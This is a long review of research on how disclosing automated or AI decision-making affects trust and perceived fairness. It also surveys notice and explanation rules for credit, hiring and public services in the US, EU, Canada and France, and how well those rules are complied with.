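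Another 2026 study, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found that disclosing AI use does not always reduce trust. It compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. The articles covered politics or lifestyle, and journalists had used AI either a little or a lot. In interviews, about two-thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures, and most of those who preferred one line still wanted more detail available on demand. An agency could act on these preferences with a short notice that links to a full explanation, although news readers and benefit claimants may want different things.

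### When someone else reveals it

Trust falls further when a third party reveals the use of AI. Schilke told Ober that this was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned." *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long et al., similarly found that revealing afterwards that AI had helped to produce a public health message substantially damaged the source's trustworthiness and perceived transparency. Audiences did not suspect that AI was involved when the messages were of professional quality and carried no disclosure.

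An organisation that cares only about trust may still prefer not to disclose that it automates decisions. If disclosure lowers trust by 16 percent and exposure lowers it by 32 percent, silence preserves more trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50 percent. Most people do not know that agencies automate decisions about benefits or loans, so an agency might reasonably expect not to be exposed. This is one argument for legal duties to give notice.

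A designer caught using AI by one client may lose only that client, but everyone claiming from a large public welfare program can learn about its use of automated decisions at once, from a single newspaper investigation. Waldman and Martin's respondents gave secret government programs very low ratings, which suggests that the reaction could be severe.

### From work tasks to benefits and sentences

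People may react differently to an automated benefit decision than to a colleague who uses ChatGPT. They object to the colleague partly because she seems to be avoiding work she should do herself. A claimant may not mind whether an official calculates her payment by hand, as long as it is correct, but she may care whether anyone tried to be fair. In Tyler's Chicago survey, how hard officials tried to be fair had the largest weight in people's judgments of a procedure, so a notice that a decision was automated could reduce trust if it suggested that nobody had tried.

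The size of the loss should also depend on how normal automation seems. Most Swedes think it appropriate for computers to make decisions about tax returns, but few think so about income support. If Schilke and Reimann's proposed mechanism is right, a notice on a tax assessment should do less damage than one on a refusal of income support. The damage should also shrink as automation becomes more common, but the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says it is unclear whether this will happen.

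Experiments in recruitment more closely resemble an organisation's decision about a person. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. One group read that AI would match them with employers, another read that a human would, and a third read nothing about who would do the matching. Participation was about a quarter lower in the AI group than in either of the others.

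Jobseekers who were told nothing took part about as often as those told that a human would match them. The gap in participation between the human and algorithm groups was therefore a good estimate of the effect of disclosure, as one would expect if most people assume a human is in charge. But the experiment measured participation, not perceived legitimacy. It examined how AI changes jobseekers' expectations of competition, and some may have stayed away because they thought their chances were poor.

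*No Thanks, Dear AI!* (Keppeler, 2024) reports a field experiment with a public organisation that was approaching possible recruits. Among 2,000 candidates, those told that the organisation had used AI were significantly less interested in an offer than those who were not told. This effect was in the same direction as in the experiments on work tasks. However, the candidates had not lost anything. The organisation had picked them out as promising, and they could ignore the message without consequence.

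A benefit claimant or defendant who loses trust after learning about the software still needs the money or still has to serve the sentence, so she is more likely to complain, appeal or feel resentful than to lose interest. She has also just received a result that matters to her, and fairness heuristic theory predicts that the notice will affect her most if she cannot tell whether that result is right.

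A claimant's letter may also contain reasons and a way to appeal, which most of the experiments on AI use at work leave out. Henning and Langenbach's results suggest that specific reasons could offset much of the negative effect of disclosure, and Martin and Waldman's suggest that an appeal helps most after a refusal. The benefits of the two may not simply add together, because the reasons may affect whether she appeals. If she learns that the program used the wrong income figure, she has grounds to appeal and something to prove. If she learns that her income really was too high, she may accept the refusal and not appeal.

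## Experiments in which the decision was real

Most participants in the experiments described so far judged decisions that could not affect them. When a decision changes someone's pay, researchers can observe how she responds, such as by working less hard or picking a different decision-maker. They can also ask her opinion after she has won or lost something.

### Working for an algorithm

Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University hired Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for short paid tasks. They wanted to know whether people's views on AI in government change as a result of working for an "AI boss", as King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) calls it. Of the 2,375 workers they invited to do the tasks, 1,502 completed the final survey.

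| Stage | What the worker did | What varied at random |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Answered a survey that included questions on AI in public policy | Nothing |
| Three days later | Learned which task she would do, and who had assigned it | An algorithm or a member of staff; the $3 task or the $1 task |
| Straight afterwards | Read eight expert comments and rated their tone | Mostly positive comments on AI, mostly negative ones, or comments on fashion |
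| 4–7 days after the task | Answered another survey, apparently for a different employer | Nothing |

In the first survey, workers said how far they would support using an algorithm instead of a human for eight kinds of government decision, including where police patrol, who gets parole and who gets food stamps. They also read about the two tasks, cataloguing short texts for $1 and rating comments for $3. The rating task supposedly suited people good at seeing the bigger picture. Each worker then read that an algorithm, or a named colleague such as Danielle, had judged the worker suitable or less suitable for the better-paid task, based on earlier answers.

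In fact, Margalit and Raviv had assigned the tasks at random, and both groups did the same work. The $2 difference in pay was real, but nobody had assessed the workers. Any average difference between the algorithm and human groups therefore came from what workers were told about who had decided.

Workers who read that an algorithm had assigned their task were less satisfied with the assignment and put in less effort. They also seemed to rate the comments less accurately, but this difference was only marginally significant. More than a third of workers left feedback on the decision, mostly after missing out on the better-paid task. One objected that "an algorithm doesn't know me personally", and another made a similar complaint about a human decision-maker: "Danielle has no idea who I am or what I can do."

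Being assigned by an algorithm did not change workers' support for AI in public policy. The estimated effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on a standardised scale, and none was statistically significant. The largest had a standard error of about 0.007, so a true effect above 0.025 is unlikely. There was also no effect immediately after the task, and it made no difference whether workers had got the task they wanted.

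People can work better when an algorithm assigns their tasks. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day experiment with the Chinese company Alibaba, in which warehouse workers picked products from lists. According to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, workers who got their lists from an algorithm thought the assignment fairer and were 16 to 18 percent more efficient. The result may differ from Margalit and Raviv's because their message judged people's ability, which a list of products does not do. Warehouse workers may also suspect a supervisor of having favourites. The study was small, with 50 workers according to Olin Blog (2021).

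### The effect of information

Reading mostly positive comments about AI moved workers 0.043 to 0.045 points towards supporting AI in public policy. This effect was at least four times the largest estimate for being assigned by an algorithm. It was still present several days later in a survey that seemed unrelated to the task.

Workers who read positive comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read nothing about it to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Those who read negative comments were 8 points less likely. Views on using AI for parole and restraining orders hardly changed. Support for AI had been lowest for decisions of this kind, so information may have the least effect on opinions about the uses people most oppose.

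Sceptical workers became more supportive after reading comments about benefits, and supportive workers became less so after reading about risks. Negative comments had little effect on workers who were already sceptical. The tone of the fashion comments made no difference, so the effect did not come from reading positive or negative comments in general.

Accuracy was the most persuasive benefit, chosen by 26 percent of those who read positive comments. Only 7 percent chose the comment that AI might judge more consistently than people, who can be tired or emotional. This fits Tyler's Chicago survey, in which consistency mattered little.

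### Why experience did not change political opinion

Margalit and Raviv suggest that people may not connect an algorithm that hands out work with one that helps decide on parole. Earlier research found that people rarely draw political conclusions from personal experience unless the media or politicians make the link for them. Or people may see the connection but judge government AI by its effects on society rather than by their own experience. A third possibility is that experience affects opinions only about similar decisions. A worker turned down by an algorithm might then oppose algorithms in government hiring, which was not among the eight decisions in the survey. The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right.

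The message about the assignment gave workers case awareness. The comments were closer to general awareness, but they included arguments about AI as well as the fact that organisations use it. If public services work the same way, telling claimants that software decided their cases could change how they deal with the agency without changing their views on the policy. Political pressure would then depend more on journalists, auditors and campaigners than on notices to claimants.

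This is open to doubt, because Margalit and Raviv's workers would have had to generalise from a private employer to the state, whereas a claimant's letter comes from the state itself. She may not need a journalist to tell her that it concerns government. Margalit and Raviv propose studying people to whom an algorithm has granted or refused a visa, permit or benefit.

The experiment also shows that people may not remember who made a decision even after being told. The message named the decision-maker several times, but days later only about 73 percent of the algorithm group knew that an algorithm had assigned them. In the human group, 10 percent wrongly believed the same. Margalit and Raviv also found no effect on opinion when they estimated it for workers who had taken in the message, so forgetting does not explain the lack of an effect.

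### Choosing who divides the money

Unlike the workers on Mechanical Turk, who had no say in who assigned them, participants in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) could state a preference for a human or an algorithm. Nearly all were students, and they earned tokens by winning a coin toss, counting zeros in a grid and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. Each member of a pair said whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, the choice was made at random. Participants then rated the result.

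The human decision-maker was another participant, who earned a flat €10 and whose only instruction was to "make a fair decision". The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people in an earlier survey. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by counting and the other had earned none, 76 percent of them had left the tokens as they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76 percent.

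Players chose the algorithm in about 64 percent of the 1,152 choices. Fear of bias does not seem to explain this. Everyone had earlier picked a favourite from two paintings, and sharing a taste in paintings is enough to make some people favour one another. In one version of the experiment, players could see one another's picks and the human decider's. They chose the algorithm 65 percent of the time when the human shared only the other player's taste, and 63 percent when the human shared only their own.

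Once they had seen the results, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than the algorithm's on seven-point scales of fairness and satisfaction, after adjusting for how many tokens they gained or lost. Getting the decision-maker they had asked for made no difference to their ratings. An algorithm could therefore win majority support in an agency's consultation, and people might still accept the algorithm's decisions a little less readily than a human's.

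Ending up with fewer tokens lowered fairness ratings by 0.90 points, nearly four times the 0.24-point effect of having an algorithm decide. Ratings fell by 1.38 points when a decision followed no consistent principle of fairness, whoever made it. This was true of 13 percent of the algorithm's decisions and 3 percent of the humans', a difference that would widen the average gap in fairness ratings between algorithm and human decisions from 0.24 to about 0.38 points.

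Judging by Chugunova and Luhan's figures, making algorithms more consistent would not overcome their lower ratings, although the researchers expect that it probably would. The quarter-point gap is what remains after they allow for inconsistency, and an algorithm that was never inconsistent would gain only about 0.04 points over humans who are inconsistent 3 percent of the time.

It is also unclear whether participants preferred the algorithm because it was an algorithm. They knew that it drew on the views of several hundred people, while the alternative was one stranger. Chugunova and Luhan point out that participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, so participants were probably not just avoiding the risk of an eccentric individual. But someone who doesn't mind risk may still think that hundreds of opinions are fairer than one. The preference may therefore not extend to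 programs that don't draw on many people's views, such as a bank's scoring program.

### Choosing who punishes

Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, studied penalties using a public goods game, in which each player earns the most by keeping her money but the group earns the most if everyone shares. Four players had 200 points each and decided how many to put into a common fund. Every point in the fund gave each player half a point. Anyone who contributed fewer than 200 points received a penalty and could choose whether a computer or a fifth participant imposed it.

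In one version, the computer and the human had to apply the same table of penalties. In another, each contribution had two possible penalties, and the computer picked one at random while the human was free to choose. For example, a player who had put in 100 points might lose 95 or 150. In a third version, players did not know how large the penalty would be.

Players who had kept back a lot preferred the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be. They may have expected a person to be angry with them. They rated human and computer penalties as similarly fair, except that they thought the milder penalty was fairer when a human chose it. They seem to have given the human credit for mercy, but not the computer, which chose at random. This fits Tyler's survey, in which people gave a lot of weight to an official's effort to be fair.

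If the same is true of banks, telling a borrower that software made the decision would reduce her trust more when the decision was lenient than when it was harsh. She might be less grateful for an extra month to pay if she learned that a program, rather than an employee, had granted it. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review suggests the opposite, since it found that procedures matter more after a bad result. The game is not strong evidence against that finding, because players rated only the punisher they had chosen, and those who chose a human may have been hoping for mercy and been especially pleased to get it.

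People may also accept a rule from AI as readily as one from a person. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans 20 coins worth $0.10 each, which disappeared one per second. Participants could stop this at any time and keep the remaining coins, but the rule was to wait for a signal. Obeying cost them $1.20, and nobody enforced the rule. 64.3 percent obeyed when ChatGPT had set the rule, compared with 63.9 percent when another online participant had.

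The similarity does not show that people regard AI as a legitimate authority, because they may simply be in the habit of obeying instructions. Many people also follow pointless rules set by researchers. Neither ChatGPT nor a stranger on a survey platform has any right to give participants orders. A welfare office, by contrast, claims a right to decide, which a claimant can accept or dispute.

### Small stakes and no uninformed group

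Losing $2 is significant on an eight-minute job, but it does not put anyone's rent at risk. Someone who loses her benefits has much more reason to ask who is responsible, so the lack of a political effect among Mechanical Turk workers may not apply to her. These workers also take jobs from strangers through a website every day, and may find an algorithmic manager less surprising than most people would. Margalit and Raviv reduced this problem by excluding the most active workers. Their finding about information may soon be out of date. Only 15 percent of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, and Margalit and Raviv warn that people may become less open to new information if parties take sides on AI.

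More was at stake for the 70,000 job applicants in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025). Some were interviewed by a human recruiter, some by an AI voice agent, and some could choose between them. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, nearly four in five of those with a choice picked the AI. They may have picked it because it could interview them sooner. Human recruiters also made all the hiring decisions, so the applicants were not choosing to let software decide.

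Most of the workplace experiments took place in private companies. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) is an exception, set in Peru's environmental enforcement agency. When an algorithm instead of a manager drew up analysts' case lists, the share of cases completed on time fell by 5 percentage points. The managers may have drawn up better lists, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the analysts resented the algorithm.

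An experiment in a call centre separated these two effects. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) studied 265 new employees of an Asian financial company who collected overdue loan payments. The company randomly varied whether AI or a manager gave them feedback on their calls, and separately varied which of the two it named as the source. About half the employees were therefore told the wrong source. The table shows the average amount each group collected per day, in local currency.

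| Who gave the feedback | Employees told it was a manager | Employees told it was AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,882 | 11,212 | −5.6% |
| A manager | 10,489 | 9,994 | −4.7% |

Feedback from AI was more useful, and employees who received it collected 12.9 percent more on average. But employees who believed their feedback came from AI collected 5.4 percent less, and the drop was similar whether or not the belief was true. They trusted the feedback less and worried more that AI would replace them.

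Like Margalit and Raviv's experiment and the games, this one had no uninformed group. It probably still comes close to measuring the effect of disclosure, because managers had always given the feedback at the call centre and none of the employees had received any from AI before. An employee told nothing about the source would most likely have assumed that the feedback came from a manager.

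## Notice rules in operation: credit, hiring and public services

In the experiments, researchers told people who had made a decision, but in ordinary life whether people find out depends mostly on the law. American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, and legislators have since required employers, public agencies and users of AI to give notice. Evaluating these requirements means finding out whether organisations send the notice, whether recipients understand it, and whether more of them then challenge decisions. There is least evidence on challenges, although making them possible is one of the main reasons for requiring notice.

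### What American lenders must explain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender that refuses someone credit to send an adverse action notice, which either gives the principal reasons or tells the applicant that she has a right to receive them. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the duty dates from amendments made in 1976 and also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit. It was meant to prevent discrimination, since a lender that has to state its reasons will find it harder to hide a bad one, and to educate refused applicants. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) quotes a passage from the legislative history which says that these applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient".

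Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons given for a denial must be specific. According to the text quoted on the forum BankersOnline, telling an applicant that she missed the qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards is not enough.

The reasons can still be very short. The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), says in its official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may therefore write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must give the true reason even when the connection with repayment is obscure, as with "age of automobile". The CFPB thinks that giving more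 than four reasons is unlikely to help.

None of this requires the lender to mention software. If a scoring program refused the application, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If an employee refused it, they must come from the factors the employee reviewed. If the lender used both, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if her score fell in a grey band and an employee then turned her down. If a program rejects one woman for moving house too recently and a loan officer rejects another for the same reason, the two can receive identical letters. This fits what Congress wanted, since both women need to know what to correct and either decision could be discriminatory.

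The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives applicants a further clue. If the lender used a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects data on people's debts, the U.S. Code requires it to disclose:

- any credit score it used
- the bureau's name and contact details
- the fact that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it
- her right to a free copy of her report within 60 days, and to dispute errors in it

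People who get a loan on much worse terms than many other customers are also entitled to a notice. A careful reader may guess from it that a computer produced her credit score, but she can't tell whether anyone at the bank looked at her file afterwards.

An American applicant can learn from a refusal letter why she was refused and where to dispute her data, without learning that the decision was automated. OQ, the German borrower whose case reached the CJEU, knew about the scoring company but not which items had lowered her score. The American letter is more useful than what OQ knew to someone whose file contains a mistake, but less useful to someone who might want to ask whether the program treats thousands of people wrongly.

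Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons to give. When a lender uses a scoring system, the CFPB accepts at least two methods for choosing them. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for applicants who barely passed or for all applicants. In the invented example below, the lender reports the two factors with the largest shortfalls.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who barely passed | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
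|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 15 | 75 | 35 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 38 | 18 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 30 | 20 | 32 | 22 |

The letter would list length of residence and existing debts under the first method, and payment history and existing debts under the second. Both letters would be honest, but an applicant who got the first might stay at her address for another year without realising that her payment history was her greatest weakness compared with other applicants.

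The choice is harder with machine-learning models. On a scorecard, each factor has its own points. In a more complex model, a recent move might count against someone only if she also has large debts, so the move has no fixed number of points. Lenders then have to estimate how much each factor mattered, and different methods can give different results.

### The regulator's withdrawn guidance

According to the privacy group EPIC, a 2022 CFPB circular stated that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) bars lenders from ticking the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if it does not accurately describe why they refused.

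The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with one from 2024 on algorithmic scores in hiring. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said that it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It added that the withdrawal was not necessarily final, but that in the meantime it would not give priority to pursuing companies that departed from the guidance.

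The withdrawal of the 2022 circular did not remove the duty to give reasons. The National Consumer Law Center, which supports consumers' lawyers, points out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations did not change (NCLC, 2025). The CFPB had also not criticised the content of any particular circular. The official interpretation of Regulation B already requires every lender that uses a scoring system to give accurate reasons, so a lawyer can make the circular's argument without citing it.

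A larger change followed on 22 April 2026, when the CFPB amended other parts of Regulation B. The amendment left adverse action notices unchanged, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Since the amendment took effect on 21 July 2026, the regulation has no longer recognised disparate impact claims under the Act, which allege that a neutral-looking rule harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Fair-housing campaigners have asked a federal court to cancel the amendment.

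Suppose several refused applicants compare letters and find that all list "length of residence" as a reason, and a statistician shows that this factor excludes far more Black applicants than White ones. Before July 2026, they could have used Regulation B to challenge the scoring rule. Now they would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, prove that the lender intended to discriminate, or rely on another law, such as the Fair Housing Act for mortgages. Applicants still get the same letters, but it is now harder to use them to win a ruling that would help other borrowers.

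Enforcement has also weakened. The law firm Goodwin reports in *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) that the CFPB largely suspended new rules and enforcement on credit reporting, while it received a record number of complaints about credit reporting in 2025. State authorities and other federal regulators can still act.

### European rules and the two credit-scoring cases

The GDPR comes closer to requiring case awareness, because organisations must tell people about any automated decision-making covered by Article 22. They must also give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data from somebody else. Article 15 lets the person ask for the same information later.

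Article 22 prohibits the solely automated decisions it covers unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person express their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

A bank can meet Article 13 with a paragraph in the privacy policy that a customer accepts when she applies. It does not have to repeat the information when it refuses her, which is when she has most reason to care. She can request it then under Article 15, but only if she thinks to ask.

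Both of the borrowers whose cases reached the CJEU did ask. The table shows what each had learned and what the court decided.

| | OQ (Germany, C‑634/21) | CK (Austria, C‑203/22) |
|---|---|---|
| What the borrower knew | A lender had refused a loan after getting negative information from SCHUFA | A mobile phone operator had refused a contract after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet |
| What the borrower asked for | The data that SCHUFA held, and erasure of entries that OQ thought wrong | Meaningful information about the logic behind the check |
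| What the company gave | The score and an outline of the method | Information that did not explain how a good score had led to a refusal |
| What the court decided in 2023 and 2025 | Producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it | The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data |

In OQ's case, the court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender made the decision, OQ would have to ask the lender for an explanation it did not have, while SCHUFA, which had one, would owe her nothing under these rules. Each company could then refer her to the other. Under American law, the bureau may truthfully say that it did not make the decision, but the lender has to give the reasons.

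CK's case dealt with trade secrets, which SCHUFA had also given as its reason for withholding details. A company can't refuse an explanation just by calling it secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which can check whether it is really a trade secret and then weighs the company's interest against the borrower's. The borrower may never see the information. The court in CK's case also ruled out national laws that always put trade secrets first.

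Both borrowers already knew which company had scored them, so the judgments did not give either of them case awareness. That knowledge allowed them to sue. A borrower who believes that a bank employee turned her down has no reason to write to SCHUFA. Court cases therefore show what the law gives to people who know about the software, but not how many others never sue because they don't know about it.

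If an American lender had refused OQ, it would have had to send her the reasons, or notice of her right to them, within 30 days. She waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling. But an American letter might give only "length of residence" as the reason, while CK was entitled to an explanation of how the company had used the data. The European right provides a fuller explanation, but the American one is easier to discover because the lender must send the reasons or the notice without being asked.

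### Newer duties to disclose the software

Newer laws specifically require organisations to disclose that they use software to make decisions. These laws differ in which systems they cover, when the affected person finds out, and what she can ask for afterwards.

| Rule | What the person learns | What she can then get | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 26(11) and 86 | That a high-risk AI system makes or helps to make decisions about her | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 in the Act as adopted; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for these uses |
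| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Before the decision, that the organisation uses AI; after an unfavourable decision, the principal reasons and how AI contributed | Correction of wrong data, and an appeal with human review where feasible | Legislators moved it from February to June 2026, leaving time for further changes |
| California's privacy regulations | Before a significant decision, that a business uses automated decision-making technology | A way to opt out, with exceptions, and an account of how the technology was used on her data | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using it |
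| Quebec's private-sector privacy law | By the time of the decision, that software alone made it | The data used, the main factors, and a chance to put her case to an employee who can review it | September 2023 |
| Canada's federal directive | Before the decision, that a system will make it or assist | An explanation, with more detail for systems that have a greater impact | April 2020 |
| France's code on dealings between the public and the administration | In the decision itself, that an agency used an algorithm | The data, the parameters and their weights as applied to her, and how far the algorithm contributed | 2017 |

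High-risk systems under the AI Act include programs that screen job applicants, score creditworthiness or assess eligibility for public benefits, as well as some that assist judges. The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only if the decision significantly affects the person and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right.

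The reach of a notice rule depends heavily on whether it covers systems that only assist a person. Suppose a bank employee glances at a credit score and nearly always follows it. The AI Act would cover the score because it assists a decision. Quebec's law applies only to decisions that software makes alone, so the employee's glance may be enough to take the decision outside the law. California's regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and merely approving the output does not count as real human involvement. But many loan applications in California fall outside the regulations because the state's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers.

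The French rule is the strictest about placement, since the statement must appear in the decision itself. An agency must also explain, on request, how the algorithm applied to that particular person. Since July 2020, a decision made by software alone is void if the statement is missing. The rule has exceptions, including one for information that could undermine the detection of offences. The French family benefits agency made a similar argument when it refused to release its welfare-scoring code.

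Many French universities use software to sort applicants before a committee makes offers. Legislators also exempted them from the duty to mention this, to protect the secrecy of the committees' discussions. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council accepted the exemption on the condition that each university publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it used an algorithm. Applicants therefore learn in general terms how algorithms were used, but only after the decisions about them have been made.

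A notice given with a decision cannot help people who never deal with the decision-maker, such as the women in the complaint Katyal describes, who never saw the job advertisements on Facebook.

### Whether organisations send the notice

Researchers have examined New York City's Local Law 144 more closely than any other notice rule. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to tell applicants about them, commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias, and publish the audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found that 18 employers (about 5 percent) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3 percent) had posted a notice.

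The students found no notice from 97 percent of employers, but that doesn't show that these employers broke the law. An employer might not use an automated hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might also have sent the notice by email, which the law allows, or hidden it on a page that the students didn't find. The term "null compliance" refers to this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing notice is a violation.

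The true compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covered. Thirteen posted notices, so the rate would be 65 percent if the law covered 20 employers and 6.5 percent if it covered 200. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because there is no reliable count of employers that use the tools.

Employers have a lot of room to decide that the law does not apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same program on the same people, and only one would have to tell the applicants. An employer could avoid this duty by stating that it gives interviews slightly more weight than the score, and applicants have no way to check.

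The penalties may also be too small. The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, which *Null Compliance* puts at no more than $547,500 a year. A published audit that reveals bias could lead to a discrimination lawsuit costing more than that. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, a rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. If 50 percent of men pass a screening, for example, the ratio is above 0.8 when more than 40 percent of women pass. Employers with worse figures may have kept them private to avoid lawsuits, or decided that the law did not apply to them.

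By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 116 public audits, which they describe as very difficult to find and archive. They included every audit they could find, whereas the students checked a set of employers, so the rise from 18 to 116 does not show that compliance improved.

State auditors later examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In December 2025 they reported that enforcement was "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's own reviewers had found one, as the compliance site RiskTemplate reports in *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*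 (2026). Because these violations are only possible ones, they do not solve the problem of null compliance, but they do show that two groups of officials can review the same companies and reach very different results.

In a press release reposted by the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the state comptroller concluded that job applicants are often unaware when AI screens them. This is a serious weakness in a law that depends on complaints, because applicants who don't know they should have received a notice are unlikely to complain that it is missing. The French rule has the same problem. A decision made by software alone is void without the required statement, but someone first has to discover that software made it. No one appears to have published a count of how many French decisions carry the statement.

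Compliance with the older American credit rules is probably higher. Lenders have had decades to build the required letters into their systems, and every refused applicant who hears nothing for 30 days has a reason to ask. Because the duty applies to every refusal, whether or not software was involved, she can notice that a letter is missing without knowing how the decision was made.

*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, from Columbia News Service, reports that some New York employers responded to Local Law 144 by avoiding AI hiring tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. A duty to notify applicants can therefore change how organisations make decisions before any applicant reads a notice. A low number of notices could also partly reflect less use of the software.

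### What public registers add

Registers let journalists, lawyers and researchers find systems that the people affected have never heard of, but they are only as complete as agencies' reports of the tools they use. New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools under a separate law, Local Law 35. A city spokesperson told Route Fifty that the March 2026 list contained a record number of tools. Its article, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), also describes a state audit that criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools.

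When a public register of algorithms grows, agencies may be using more algorithms, reporting more of those they already had, or both. To find out, an auditor would have to compare the register with a separately compiled list, as Dutch auditors did when they found most systems missing from the national register. The AI Act will add an EU-wide database in which public authorities must register their use of most kinds of high-risk systems.

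Even a complete register would not show a claimant whether a program had flagged her own claim, and she would have to know that the register exists. A lawyer who is already suspicious is more likely to check it, and could use an entry to work out what to ask for in a client's case. There seem to be no published figures on how often lawyers do this.

### Whether people understand what they receive

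An organisation can meet its duty with a notice that hardly anyone understands. The American credit letter may contain two similar-looking lists, one of the main reasons for the refusal and one of up to four or five key factors that lowered the credit score. Under the CFPB's interpretation, a lender may not use the second list in place of the first, because it could have refused for a reason unrelated to the score. An applicant might read that too many recent applications lowered her score, and a few lines later that the lender refused her because of her income.

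The letter also does not have to say what would have changed the result. If it gives "existing debts" as a reason, she cannot tell whether she would have had to pay off $200 or $20,000. In CK's case, the CJEU went further, suggesting that a company might explain a decision by showing how far different data would have changed it. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, reasons specific to the applicant improved perceived fairness more than general ones did, but nobody asked whether respondents could have acted on them.

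Under New York's law, an applicant who finds a tool's bias audit learns how often it passed men and women, or members of different racial groups, but not how it scored her or why. *Null Compliance* found that problems of access and usability limited how much the law helped ordinary job seekers. The investigators had been asked to look for the audits and notices, so people who are simply applying for jobs are likely to get less out of them.

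The law relies on applicants using this information to avoid employers with biased tools. To do so, they would need to find the audit before applying, understand the ratios and have other jobs to choose from. Employers do not have to offer an alternative to the tool unless another law requires one, for example for people with disabilities. No law requires employers to publish figures on bias among human recruiters either, so applicants can't tell whether a person would treat them better.

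Public knowledge of the rules is also poor. Many people in the Dutch survey believed they had a right that does not exist. People who make this mistake, or who do not know about their right to human intervention, may misread even a correct notice.

Researchers could test comprehension directly and fairly easily by contacting people a week after a refusal, asking what had counted against them and what they could do next, and comparing the answers with the letters. They could also ask whether a person or a program had made the decision. Lenders have sent the credit letter for about fifty years, but there do not appear to be published figures on how well recipients understand it, or even a reliable estimate of how many read it.

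### Whether more people challenge decisions

The CFPB's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) estimated that at least 40 million people a year obtained a copy of their credit file from one of the three largest bureaus. The trade magazine F&I and Showroom, reporting on the same study, put the figure at 44 million, or fewer than one in five people with a file. In 2011, people contacted the bureaus about 8 million times to start disputes, which covered between 32 and 38 million items.

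These figures show that people can challenge data in large numbers without anyone telling them that software made a decision. The figures don't show how many disputes began with a refusal letter. People also check their files before applying for a mortgage, after identity theft, or because they pay for a monitoring service. Some contact more than one bureau about the same error, so the 8 million contacts came from fewer than 8 million people.

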